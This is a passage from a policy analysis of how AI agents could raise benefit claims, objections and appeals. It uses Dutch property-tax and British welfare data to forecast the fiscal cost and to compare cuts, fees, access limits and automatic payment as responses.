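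Many of the no-cure-no-pay firms' objections were nevertheless sound. The Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ* (2023) found that the median reduction in assessed value from their successful objections was €25,000, compared with €20,000 for other successful objections.

### The law that cut the firms' payments

A law that took effect in 2024 reduced the costs that municipalities had to repay. *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025), a Dutch tax article, reported that objections had fallen from 595,000 to 325,000 within a year and concluded that the law seemed to be working.

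The housing market probably caused most of that first fall. Between 2023 and 2024, objections from firms fell by 38 per cent and all other objections fell by 56 per cent, even though the law did little to discourage owners who objected themselves. Home values had risen by only 2.8 per cent, which gave everybody less reason to object.

The law's effect is much clearer in 2026. Values rose faster than in the year before, which should have increased objections, but objections from firms fell by 77 per cent. The Waarderingskamer noticed that the firms had almost stopped advertising. The cut in payments took about two years to change the market this much, perhaps because firms first tried to operate at lower rates.

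The law also faced a legal challenge, and in early 2025 Dutch specialists were awaiting the judgment. In June 2026 the Waarderingskamer still credited the government's measures with the fall in objections, which suggests the measures survived the challenge.

The number of valid objections that disappeared is harder to estimate. Multiplying objections by the share that changed a home's value gives about 226,000 corrected homes in 2023 and 76,000 in 2025. Some of that drop is harmless, because municipalities probably make more mistakes when prices rise quickly. But the share of objections that succeeded fell from 34 to 30 per cent, so there is no sign that the law removed mainly weak ones. The results for 2026, due in May 2027, will be more informative.

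The Waarderingskamer believes that owners still have good legal protection. Most municipalities are easy to reach, and many correct errors without a formal objection. The Waarderingskamer also found no media complaints about access, but that is weak evidence, because owners who would have answered a firm's advertisement may never learn that their valuation was wrong.

### AI and Dutch objections

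Schmitz and colleagues include the Dutch objections among their cases of agentic flooding, in which submissions become both more numerous and longer. Recent totals do not support the claim that there are more of them. Objections to home values fell by two-thirds between 2023 and 2026, while chatbots became far better and more popular.

Objections that did not come from firms rose by 39 per cent in 2026, and AI may have helped some owners to write them. But some owners must have stopped using a firm, and the 2026 figure includes complaints that municipalities settled informally. Rising values could also explain the whole increase. There were 132,000 such objections in 2025, when values rose by 5.4 per cent, and 380,000 in 2023, when they rose by 17 per cent. As a crude check, a straight line between those two years would predict about 243,000 for 2026, well above the actual 184,000, so this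 comparison gives no sign of a surge.

The Waarderingskamer's 2026 letter discusses AI only as a tool for municipalities and for its own work. Since February 2025, one municipality has used software that reads incoming objections, identifies the grounds and suggests a reply, according to Hollands Kroon's *AIBezwaar taxation*. The software may offset some of the extra reading if owners' letters become longer.

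### Charging claimants or paying intermediaries less

The British fees worked faster than the Dutch limits. British claims fell by four-fifths within a year, while the Dutch firms took until 2026 to pull back, so a government facing a sudden surge in claims would find a fee more tempting. Schmitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about obstacles in general, and report that governments have already added them in 14 of the 84 cases in their study. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests.

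The Dutch approach seems less harmful to people with valid claims, because owners could still object for free, and more did so once the firms withdrew. British workers with small claims had no such option. Cutting intermediaries' pay is also easier to defend in court than charging claimants fees, because it leaves the individual's right to claim intact.

However, a cut in intermediaries' pay would not reduce claims made through a free AI agent, which earns nothing from them. It might not even restrain firms for long. Suppose a firm earns €400 for each success and spends €60 preparing an objection, so it needs a 15 per cent chance of winning to break even. If the payment drops to €100, it needs a 60 per cent chance. If AI then cuts the preparation cost to €10, it needs only 10 per cent, so it can profit from weaker objections than it could before the reform. A government would have to keep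 lowering the payment as AI got cheaper, which would eventually leave nothing for a lawyer who examines each case properly.

A fee on each claim works whether a person, a firm or an AI agent wrote the claim. The British evidence suggests that it would most deter small claims, which are the ones that agents make newly worthwhile. It would be fairer if the tribunal refunded the fee to every winner, because workers would not depend on their employers to get it back. With a £390 fee, a worker owed £500 would then need a 61 per cent chance of winning to break even on average, instead of 89 per cent.

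Fees also don't limit the length of submissions, since a claimant who has paid can still submit 300 pages. Limits on documents and hearing time address this, and they apply equally to people with lawyers. They would not reduce the number of claims, so an office receiving both more claims and longer ones would also need another measure.

Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions forbid charging people to apply for welfare benefits. A government there could charge only for appeals, and the fee would fall on people who have just been refused a benefit and may have little money to pay.

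## A worked forecast: British benefits under cuts, fees or automatic payment

A forecast for Britain can start from cases where a government, a firm or a rule change made claiming easier, harder or more worthwhile.

| Case | What changed | Effect on claims | Cost against costing | Response and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps, Pennsylvania | Letters, with or without phone help | 5 to 12 extra claimants per 100 | No costing (a trial) | None needed |
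| Electricity discount, Portugal | Automatic payment and higher income limits | 180,000 to 801,051 households in nine months | About €75 million a year, paid by power companies | New funding rules came with the change |
| Tax refunds, Austria | Refunds without a return | 415,000 extra assessments in the first tax year | €200 million a year expected, outcome unclear | Scheme continues |
| Health insurance, Massachusetts | End of automatic enrolment | New enrolment down 33% at once | No costing known | State briefly restored it the same year |
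| Universal Credit, Britain | One claim in place of six | Take-up of about 60% in 2023, down from 65–70% | £2.4–2.5 billion a year expected, impossible to check | Stricter conditions came with the reform |
| Pension Credit, Britain | Heating payment tied to the benefit | 57,200 extra awards, 95,000 budgeted | £149–398 million, about £400 million budgeted | Ministers reversed the heating cut within 11 months |
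| Employee Retention Credit, US | Looser rules, then claim-finders | Under 80,000 claims processed in 2020, over 1.6 million in 2022 | $283 billion, $78 billion expected | Processing halted after 3½ years |
| Loan insurance, Britain | Template letters and claims companies | About 69% of eligible customers claimed | Almost £22 billion at Lloyds, £3.2 billion set aside at first | Claims deadline after eight years |
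| Medicaid work rule, US | Proof of work at least every six months | 64 in 1,000 expected to lose cover over paperwork | $326–350 billion saving expected over ten years | States offered a six-month delay |
| Employment tribunals, Britain | Fees of up to £1,200 | Claims down 66–70% | Fees recovered under a fifth of costs, a third expected | Court quashed the fees after four years |
| Property tax, Netherlands | Lower payments to firms that objected | Firms' objections down from 305,000 to 36,000 | Repaid costs down from €41 million to €14.5 million by 2025 | Full effect after two years |

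Official costings were too low in some cases and too high in others. The two big overruns, on the American tax credit and British loan insurance, involved large lump sums for past years and firms that earned a share of each award. British benefits offer little of either, so the Pension Credit rush is a better guide to the effect on the budget. It brought in only 6 to 8 of every 100 families who had been missing out.

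### The formula and its inputs

The extra spending that AI agents could cause each year is roughly

extra spending = U × a × b × s.

*U* is the money that eligible people leave unclaimed. The other three terms are shares:

- *a* is the share of non-claimants who use an agent to look for benefits or file a claim.
- *b* is the share of those users who would claim if an agent removed the burdens it can remove, such as finding the benefit and filling in the form.
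- *s* is the share of their claims that succeed.

With Policy in Practice's estimate of £24.1 billion for *U*, and 30, 50 and 80 per cent for the shares, the result is

£24.1 billion × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = £2.9 billion a year.

The cases suggest a range for each input. The upper limit for *a* at present is probably the share of people who have ever tried a chatbot, which *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) puts at 63 per cent of the British population by May 2026. Letting an agent handle a claim is a much bigger step than trying a chatbot, and pensioners and people on low incomes probably use AI less than average. Only 21 per cent of Australians had used AI to look up government services, so 10 per cent is a reasonable slow case. The middle figure of 30 per cent matches the share of people in Pennsylvania who phoned when a letter offered help.

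The Pennsylvania figures also give a range for *b* and *s* together. Of the callers who reached the state office, 23 per cent enrolled, compared with 45 per cent of those who reached a trained helper. A weak agent should do about as well as the office, and a very good one about as well as the helper.

The success rate stays at 80 per cent in every variant. Pennsylvania refused about a quarter of applicants, some for a missed appointment or a withdrawn application. An agent could prevent some of these refusals by sending reminders, but could cause others by guessing answers. The success rate in the Pension Credit rush was much lower, but many of those claims came from pensioners who were not entitled. Their claims create work for the office, but the £24.1 billion does not include the money they asked for.

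| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-claimants who use an agent (*a*) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Users who would then claim (*b*) | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Claims that succeed (*s*) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unclaimed money paid out | 2.4% | 12% | 29% |
| Extra spending a year, before corrections | £0.6 billion | £2.9 billion | £6.9 billion |

In the middle variant, claimants receive 12 per cent of the unclaimed money, almost exactly the effect of phone help in Pennsylvania. This makes the generous assumption that AI agents across Britain would do as well as trained staff whose callers had just received a letter from the state saying they probably qualified. The fast variant slightly exceeds the earlier stress test of 24 per cent, for which there was no direct evidence.

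### Correcting the headline figure

The £24.1 billion is a poor base for a forecast of government spending. About £3.0 billion of it is company discounts and free TV licences. Another £3.3 billion is Council Tax Support, which is public money, but councils fund it and it does not appear in the national forecast for welfare spending. Free school meals and Healthy Start vouchers, worth £0.1 billion, also come from other budgets.

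The largest correction is to Universal Credit. Survey estimates by Popova and colleagues imply that a typical non-claimant is due about 43 per cent as much as a typical claimant. Applying that ratio lowers the estimate of unclaimed Universal Credit from £11.1 billion to £4.8 billion.

The headline figure also leaves out the £3.7 billion that existing claimants are entitled to but don't receive. Agents might not recover all of it, because an agent that reported a worsening illness would also report a pay rise, which lowers an award.

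Multiplying *a* by *b* also assumes that agent users are as likely to need help with paperwork as anyone else, but the people who struggle most with forms probably use agents least. If 50 per cent of all non-claimants would claim with an agent's help, but only 35 per cent of those who use one would, the share paid out falls from 12 to 8.4 per cent, just above the result of the Pension Credit rush.

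| Middle variant | Unclaimed money | Extra spending a year |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | £24.1 billion | £2.9 billion |
| Without company discounts and TV licences | £21.1 billion | £2.5 billion |
| Without Council Tax Support, school meals and Healthy Start | £17.7 billion | £2.1 billion |
| With smaller Universal Credit awards | £11.3 billion | £1.4 billion |
| With money that existing claimants are missing | £15.0 billion | £1.8 billion |
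| With the overlap between inputs | £15.0 billion | £1.3 billion |

The same corrections reduce the cost of the slow variant to about £0.3 billion and the fast one to £3.0 billion. The Universal Credit adjustment has the largest effect. If unclaimed Universal Credit totals £9.6 billion, an estimate reported by the Big Issue, the middle variant would cost £1.7 billion.

The £24.1 billion total needs little further correction for linked benefits. It already counts separately much of the other help that a Pension Credit award opens up, such as Housing Benefit and Council Tax Support, so adding that help would count it twice. Some awards also offset others. Universal Credit treats Carer's Allowance as income, so a carer who already receives Universal Credit gains little cash by claiming Carer's Allowance too.

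Unclaimed disability benefits are a larger gap. Each further £1 billion of unclaimed money would add about £84 million to the middle variant. If disability benefits and discretionary help bring the total close to £30 billion, as Policy in Practice once suggested, the extra cost would be up to £0.5 billion.

The possible savings are smaller. At the middle variant's rate, the health and care savings that Safir cites would total less than £0.1 billion, spread across budgets that don't fund the benefits.

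Councils would pay about £0.3 billion more in Council Tax Support. That is a small sum nationally, but the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that 37 local authorities have received exceptional financial support so far in 2026/27, compared with one in 2017/18.

### Comparison with the official forecast

In its latest forecast, published on 28 October, the OBR expects welfare spending to rise from £352.7 billion in 2026/27 to £397.5 billion in 2029/30 and £431.3 billion in 2031/32. The government's main fiscal rule requires it to cover day-to-day spending from revenue in 2029/30, and the OBR expects the government to meet that rule with £15 billion to spare.

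| | Extra spending a year | Share of 2029/30 welfare spending | Share of the £15 billion margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | £0.3 billion | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Middle | £1.3 billion | 0.3% | 8% |
| Fast | £3.0 billion | 0.8% | 20% |
| Everyone claims everything | £15.0 billion | 3.8% | 100% |

These figures are in 2025/26 prices, so rises in benefit rates would add roughly a tenth by 2029/30. The last row leaves out refusals and is not a forecast, but it shows that complete take-up would use up the whole margin even after the corrections.

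The OBR puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56 per cent, and calculates that a margin of about £25 billion would raise it to 60 per cent. If a shrinking margin lowers the chance at the same rate, the middle variant would reduce it by about half a percentage point and the fast variant by just over one point.

Several ordinary risks are much larger. If the number of people on incapacity and disability benefits kept growing as fast as it has since the pandemic, welfare spending in 2031/32 would be about £25 billion higher than forecast. If growth fell back to its earlier rate, spending would be £13 billion lower. Since the pandemic, the average revision to forecast borrowing three years ahead has been £18 billion.

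The OBR's forecast already includes one effect of AI, a boost to productivity growth of 0.2 percentage points a year by the medium term. The OBR earlier estimated that if growth were 0.5 points lower, borrowing would be £40 billion higher by 2030/31. Scaling that estimate, the assumed AI boost could be worth up to £16 billion a year, though probably less because it builds up gradually. A shortfall in that boost could therefore hurt the public finances far more than a rise in claims.

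### Official forecasts do not yet include agents

No official forecast in these cases includes AI-driven take-up. The OBR builds its welfare forecast from population, unemployment, earnings, inflation, recent spending data and DWP's models. Its welfare section does not mention AI as a cause of claims. Schmitz and colleagues note that DWP explicitly ties benefit budgets to past take-up rates. In the United States, CMS based its estimate of Medicaid coverage losses from paperwork on recent renewals.

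Claims caused by AI would therefore enter the British forecast only after they had been made, through recent spending data, and some may be there already. In October the OBR raised its forecast for health-related Universal Credit by £3 billion a year in 2030/31, partly because new claims had been high since March. New claims for Personal Independence Payment have also been higher than expected in 2026, but assessors are approving a much smaller share of them. On balance, this lowered forecast spending on working-age disability benefits by £1 billion.

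Weak, AI-assisted applications would produce this pattern of more claims and a lower success rate, but the OBR does not attribute it to AI. Worse health or a weak job market could also raise claims, and stricter assessments could lower the approval rate. To separate these causes, DWP would need to know how claimants prepared their forms.

A forecaster could include the effect of AI agents without claiming much precision. The OBR already publishes what would happen if caseloads or interest rates differed from its central assumption, and it could do the same for take-up. Based on the corrected pool of £15.0 billion, each 5% of non-claimants who start claiming successfully would add about £0.75 billion a year to spending.

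### Extra applications, queues and appeals

The five benefits left in the forecast (Universal Credit, Carer's Allowance, Pension Credit, Child Benefit and pensioners' Housing Benefit) together have just under 4 million missed claims. In the middle variant, agents would turn about 330,000 of these into awards. At 1.7 applications per award, as in the Pension Credit rush, offices would receive about 560,000 extra applications. If each cost roughly £200 to process, as in Pennsylvania, processing would cost about £110 million in total, most of it one-off. That is less than a tenth of one year's extra benefit spending.

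For claimants, the timing of the extra applications matters more than the cost of processing them. About 110,000 would be for Pension Credit, which received 211,125 applications in 2025/26. If they all arrived in one year and DWP decided no more claims than before, it would end the year with a backlog of about 27 weeks' work. If they arrived evenly over four years, applications would be about 13 per cent higher than in 2025/26 in each year, which DWP could probably absorb with a modest increase in staff.

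Appeals could grow faster than claims. The middle variant produces about 230,000 refusals. If a quarter of these claimants appealed, tribunals would receive roughly 58,000 benefit appeals on top of the 184,000 a year implied by the April to June 2026 figures. Loosemore (2026), who helped to set up Britain's Government Digital Service, thinks in *The end to governing in prose* that AI will appeal by default. If agents appealed against all 230,000 refusals, the number of benefit appeals would more than double.

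Tribunals have little spare capacity for more appeals. The OBR puts open cases across all tribunals at 860,000, the most since 2012/13. In the middle variant, the wait for appeals is therefore likely to be the most serious problem, even though benefit spending is easier to measure.

Agents also create work that the formula leaves out. Existing claimants would send more changes of circumstances, and some applications would be longer.

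### What governments have done so far

Governments took some action in 56 per cent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Besides adding obstacles, they brought in AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases and redesigned part of the service in 13. All the redesigns were small, such as a South Korean service that checks whether a case number is genuine.

Britain could respond to the middle variant by cutting benefits, making them harder to claim or paying them automatically. Each would affect the £1.3 billion differently.

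### Lower rates or narrower eligibility

To recover £1.3 billion, the government would have to cut spending on Universal Credit and the benefits it replaced by about 1.2 per cent in 2029/30. On the average award of £6,669, that is about £80 a year. If inflation were 3.5 per cent, ministers could do this without announcing a cut by raising awards by only 2.3 per cent for one year.

Governments already save money this way. The OBR lists frozen housing support rates and a benefit cap fixed in cash terms among the policies holding down welfare spending. But current policy raises the standard Universal Credit allowance faster than inflation, so a general cut would reverse a recent decision.

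Changes to benefit rates can take effect with the next annual uprating, but changes to eligibility take much longer. EconoTimes' *UK Budget Forecast Puts Welfare Spending on Track to Reach £431 Billion* (2026) gives the timetable for reforming disability benefits: responses to two reviews by the end of 2026, a White Paper early in 2027 and legislation later that year. Any saving would probably start in 2028 or later. Cuts are also politically difficult. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham opposed a proposed £4 billion cut to housing benefit and warned that it could leave families homeless.

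Cutting rates would work however capable agents became, as Schmitz and colleagues point out, but it would not shorten the queues and might add appeals. It would also make existing claimants pay for new ones, which is questionable because the new claimants are due less and are probably better off on average.

A minimum award, below which the government would pay nothing, would avoid some of this. It would mainly remove small claims, which gave the least value for public money in Pennsylvania. It would exclude roughly the same people as a tedious form does now, but the rule would be public and apply equally to everyone. Poor people with small entitlements would still lose out, including some pensioners just below the income limit.

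### Fees and access limits

Making claims harder to submit is the quickest response. Japanese authorities blocked submissions by IP address in response to a flood of AI-written comments on an energy plan. Within weeks or months, a British office could require in-person appointments, limit the length of forms or close an online channel. A fee would more likely apply to appeals than to claims.

If an in-person identity check halved the number of extra claims, the cost of the middle variant would fall from £1.3 billion to about £0.6 billion. But if the check also caused 1 per cent of existing Universal Credit recipients to lose their award at a review, the government would save about another £1 billion a year. That is more than the saving on agent-assisted claims, and all of it would come from people entitled to the money.

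Ministers might find this convenient, because the total saving could exceed the cost of AI-driven claims. The unanswered letters in Massachusetts and CMS's forecast of Medicaid paperwork losses suggest a loss of 1 per cent or more is realistic.

An appeal fee would have a narrower effect. A £55 charge on the 58,000 extra appeals would raise only about £3 million, so it would save money mainly by deterring people from appealing. Since claimants win most of the benefit appeals that reach a hearing, many of those deterred would have had good cases. The fee could also be challenged in court on the same grounds as the employment tribunal fees.

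Limits on the number of claims per person are gentler but less useful. They would stop duplicate applications and repeated appeals but would not reduce spending on eligible people who claim once, who account for most of the cost in this forecast. Enforcing the limits requires reliable identity checks, which Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding to the most exposed services.

Some obstacles will stop working as AI improves. CAPTCHAs no longer reliably distinguish people from machines. Loosemore expects AI-generated phone and video calls to undermine requirements for human contact, and notes that a disabled person might reasonably need AI to make such calls. Loosemore also doubts that watermarks will do much to help offices recognise AI-written text. EU law requires companies to add them, but Britain is outside the EU, and anyone can run an open model that doesn't add them.

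### Automatic payment with AI processing

Automatic payment would cost more than leaving people to claim through agents. Pension Credit, Child Benefit and pensioners' Housing Benefit have about £4.2 billion unclaimed between them. If the government automated these three and reached 40 to 80 per cent of non-claimants, the range suggested by experience in Austria and Portugal, it would pay out £1.7 billion to £3.3 billion more. People would still have to claim the other benefits, where agents would add about £0.9 billion. Extra spending would total £2.6 billion to £4.3 billion a year, between 2 and 3.5 times the middle variant.

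The top of that range is probably too high, because the tax charge on high earners would take back some of the Child Benefit and officials would first have to fill gaps in their data on pensioners.

Savings on administration would not cover the difference. Processing DWP's 211,125 Pension Credit applications in 2025/26 would cost about £42 million at £200 each. The government's reason for choosing automatic payment would have to be that it wanted eligible people to receive the money, which is also the reason campaigners give.

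Automatic payment would most benefit people who would never use an agent. Evidence from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania suggests that people who don't respond to letters include some of the neediest. It would also shorten the queue for everyone else, since staff would have fewer forms to read. The main losers would be taxpayers, or existing claimants if ministers cut rates to pay for it.

Loosemore proposes an intermediate step in which the state uses its records to make an offer: "We think you're entitled to this. Tell us if we've got it wrong." He says tax returns are moving this way and the state pension mostly works like this already. Judging by the response in Massachusetts, about two-thirds of people might accept an offer that required a reply. An offer that took effect unless the person objected, as Portugal's electricity discount did, would reach more.

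This approach has a drawback even for claimants, because rules that a computer can apply leave officials less room to consider unusual circumstances. Loosemore calls this a loss but thinks it is probably unavoidable.

People would still have to claim benefits that depend on judgement. For these claims, AI could help staff sort applications, draft letters and decide routine cases. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that AI offers DWP a better route to reform than adjusting eligibility thresholds. However, Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* says governments are keener to cut costs with AI than to prepare for claims from citizens' agents. Many countries also restrict fully automated decisions by law.

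How quickly a government can introduce automatic payment depends on its data. Portugal went from announcing a plan to giving automatic discounts in about six months because its agencies could already match records. Austria took about two years. Schmitz and colleagues warn that larger redesigns can take years or even decades, so a government that waited for a surge in claims would probably be too late.

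| | Lower rates or narrower eligibility | Fees and access limits | Automatic payment with AI processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra welfare spending a year | None, if cuts match the cost | About £0.6 billion, less any awards that existing claimants lose | £2.6–4.3 billion |
| Who gains | Taxpayers, and new claimants who keep most of their award | Taxpayers, and people already in the queue | Eligible people who do not claim, with or without an agent |
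| Who loses | Existing claimants | Eligible people who cannot meet the new requirement | Taxpayers, and people whose circumstances do not fit simple rules |
| Effect on workload | Little, or more appeals | Falls quickly, but may rise again as AI improves | Falls for automated benefits |
| Time to take effect | Next uprating for rates, two years or more for eligibility | Weeks or months | Six months to several years |

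Governments can combine these measures. Savings from a modest minimum award could fund part of an automatic scheme, and page limits on appeals could start immediately while officials build the data links. Access limits alone are the cheapest option for a government that must act quickly, but also the most likely to take money from people who need it.

### What governments should do

The Economist gives the strongest warning, expecting objections, appeals and claims written with AI to overwhelm offices built for post and telephone. It calls the result a potential "tragedy of the commons". It advises rebuilding the state with AI and no longer creating rights that invite AI-written claims, and it criticises two recent British laws that gave workers and tenants new grounds for legal challenge.

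The comparison with a commons fits queues much better than budgets. Each extra tribunal case takes a judge's time and makes everyone else wait longer. A benefit payment moves money from taxpayers to someone the law already entitles to it, and most of its value is preserved. The Economist's advice is therefore more persuasive for employment disputes, where tribunals are falling far behind, than for benefits. Even there, refusing to create a right is a drastic solution to a shortage of judges, because it denies the right to people who would have used it without AI.

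Schmitz and colleagues think severe operational disruption is unlikely, mainly because governments have successfully used obstacles in earlier surges and could use them again at short notice. But they don't welcome that response, since it would remove much of the benefit that agents offer. They recommend that, before a surge begins, governments check which services are most exposed, add digital identity to those services and clarify which responses the law allows.

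The Economist and Schmitz and colleagues both want governments to redesign services, but they disagree about what will happen if governments don't. The Economist expects the state to be overwhelmed, while Schmitz and colleagues expect it to cope by making services worse. The British tribunal fees support the second prediction, because claims fell by about two-thirds when the government chose to deter them.

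Other critics object that governments already ration benefits without admitting it. Freedman writes that states make many processes difficult, often deliberately, to hold down demand. Loosemore calls this "horribly iniquitous" and argues that people who fail to get help later need other services, at greater expense. On this view, if Parliament cannot afford full take-up, it should set lower rates or narrower rules openly, so that voters can judge them.

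Defenders of burdens can reply that open cuts may hurt needier people than the forms do. If new claimants are better off than existing ones, as in Pennsylvania, cutting rates to pay for them would hurt poorer recipients. This is a real objection to cutting rates, but a much weaker one to a minimum award or a lower income limit, which can target the better-off claimants. It is also weaker for benefits with long or repeated forms, where many of those who give up are ill.

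Campaigners such as Policy in Practice and Age UK want everyone to receive the benefits the law grants them. In a paper for retired civil servants, Safir calls for a national strategy to achieve this. On the corrected figures, full take-up would cost about £15 billion a year, slightly less than the £16 billion by which the OBR expects welfare spending to grow in an average year after 2026/27. That is expensive but conceivable, especially if the government phased it in over several years. The government would also have to raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow more, and the current budget provides for none of these.
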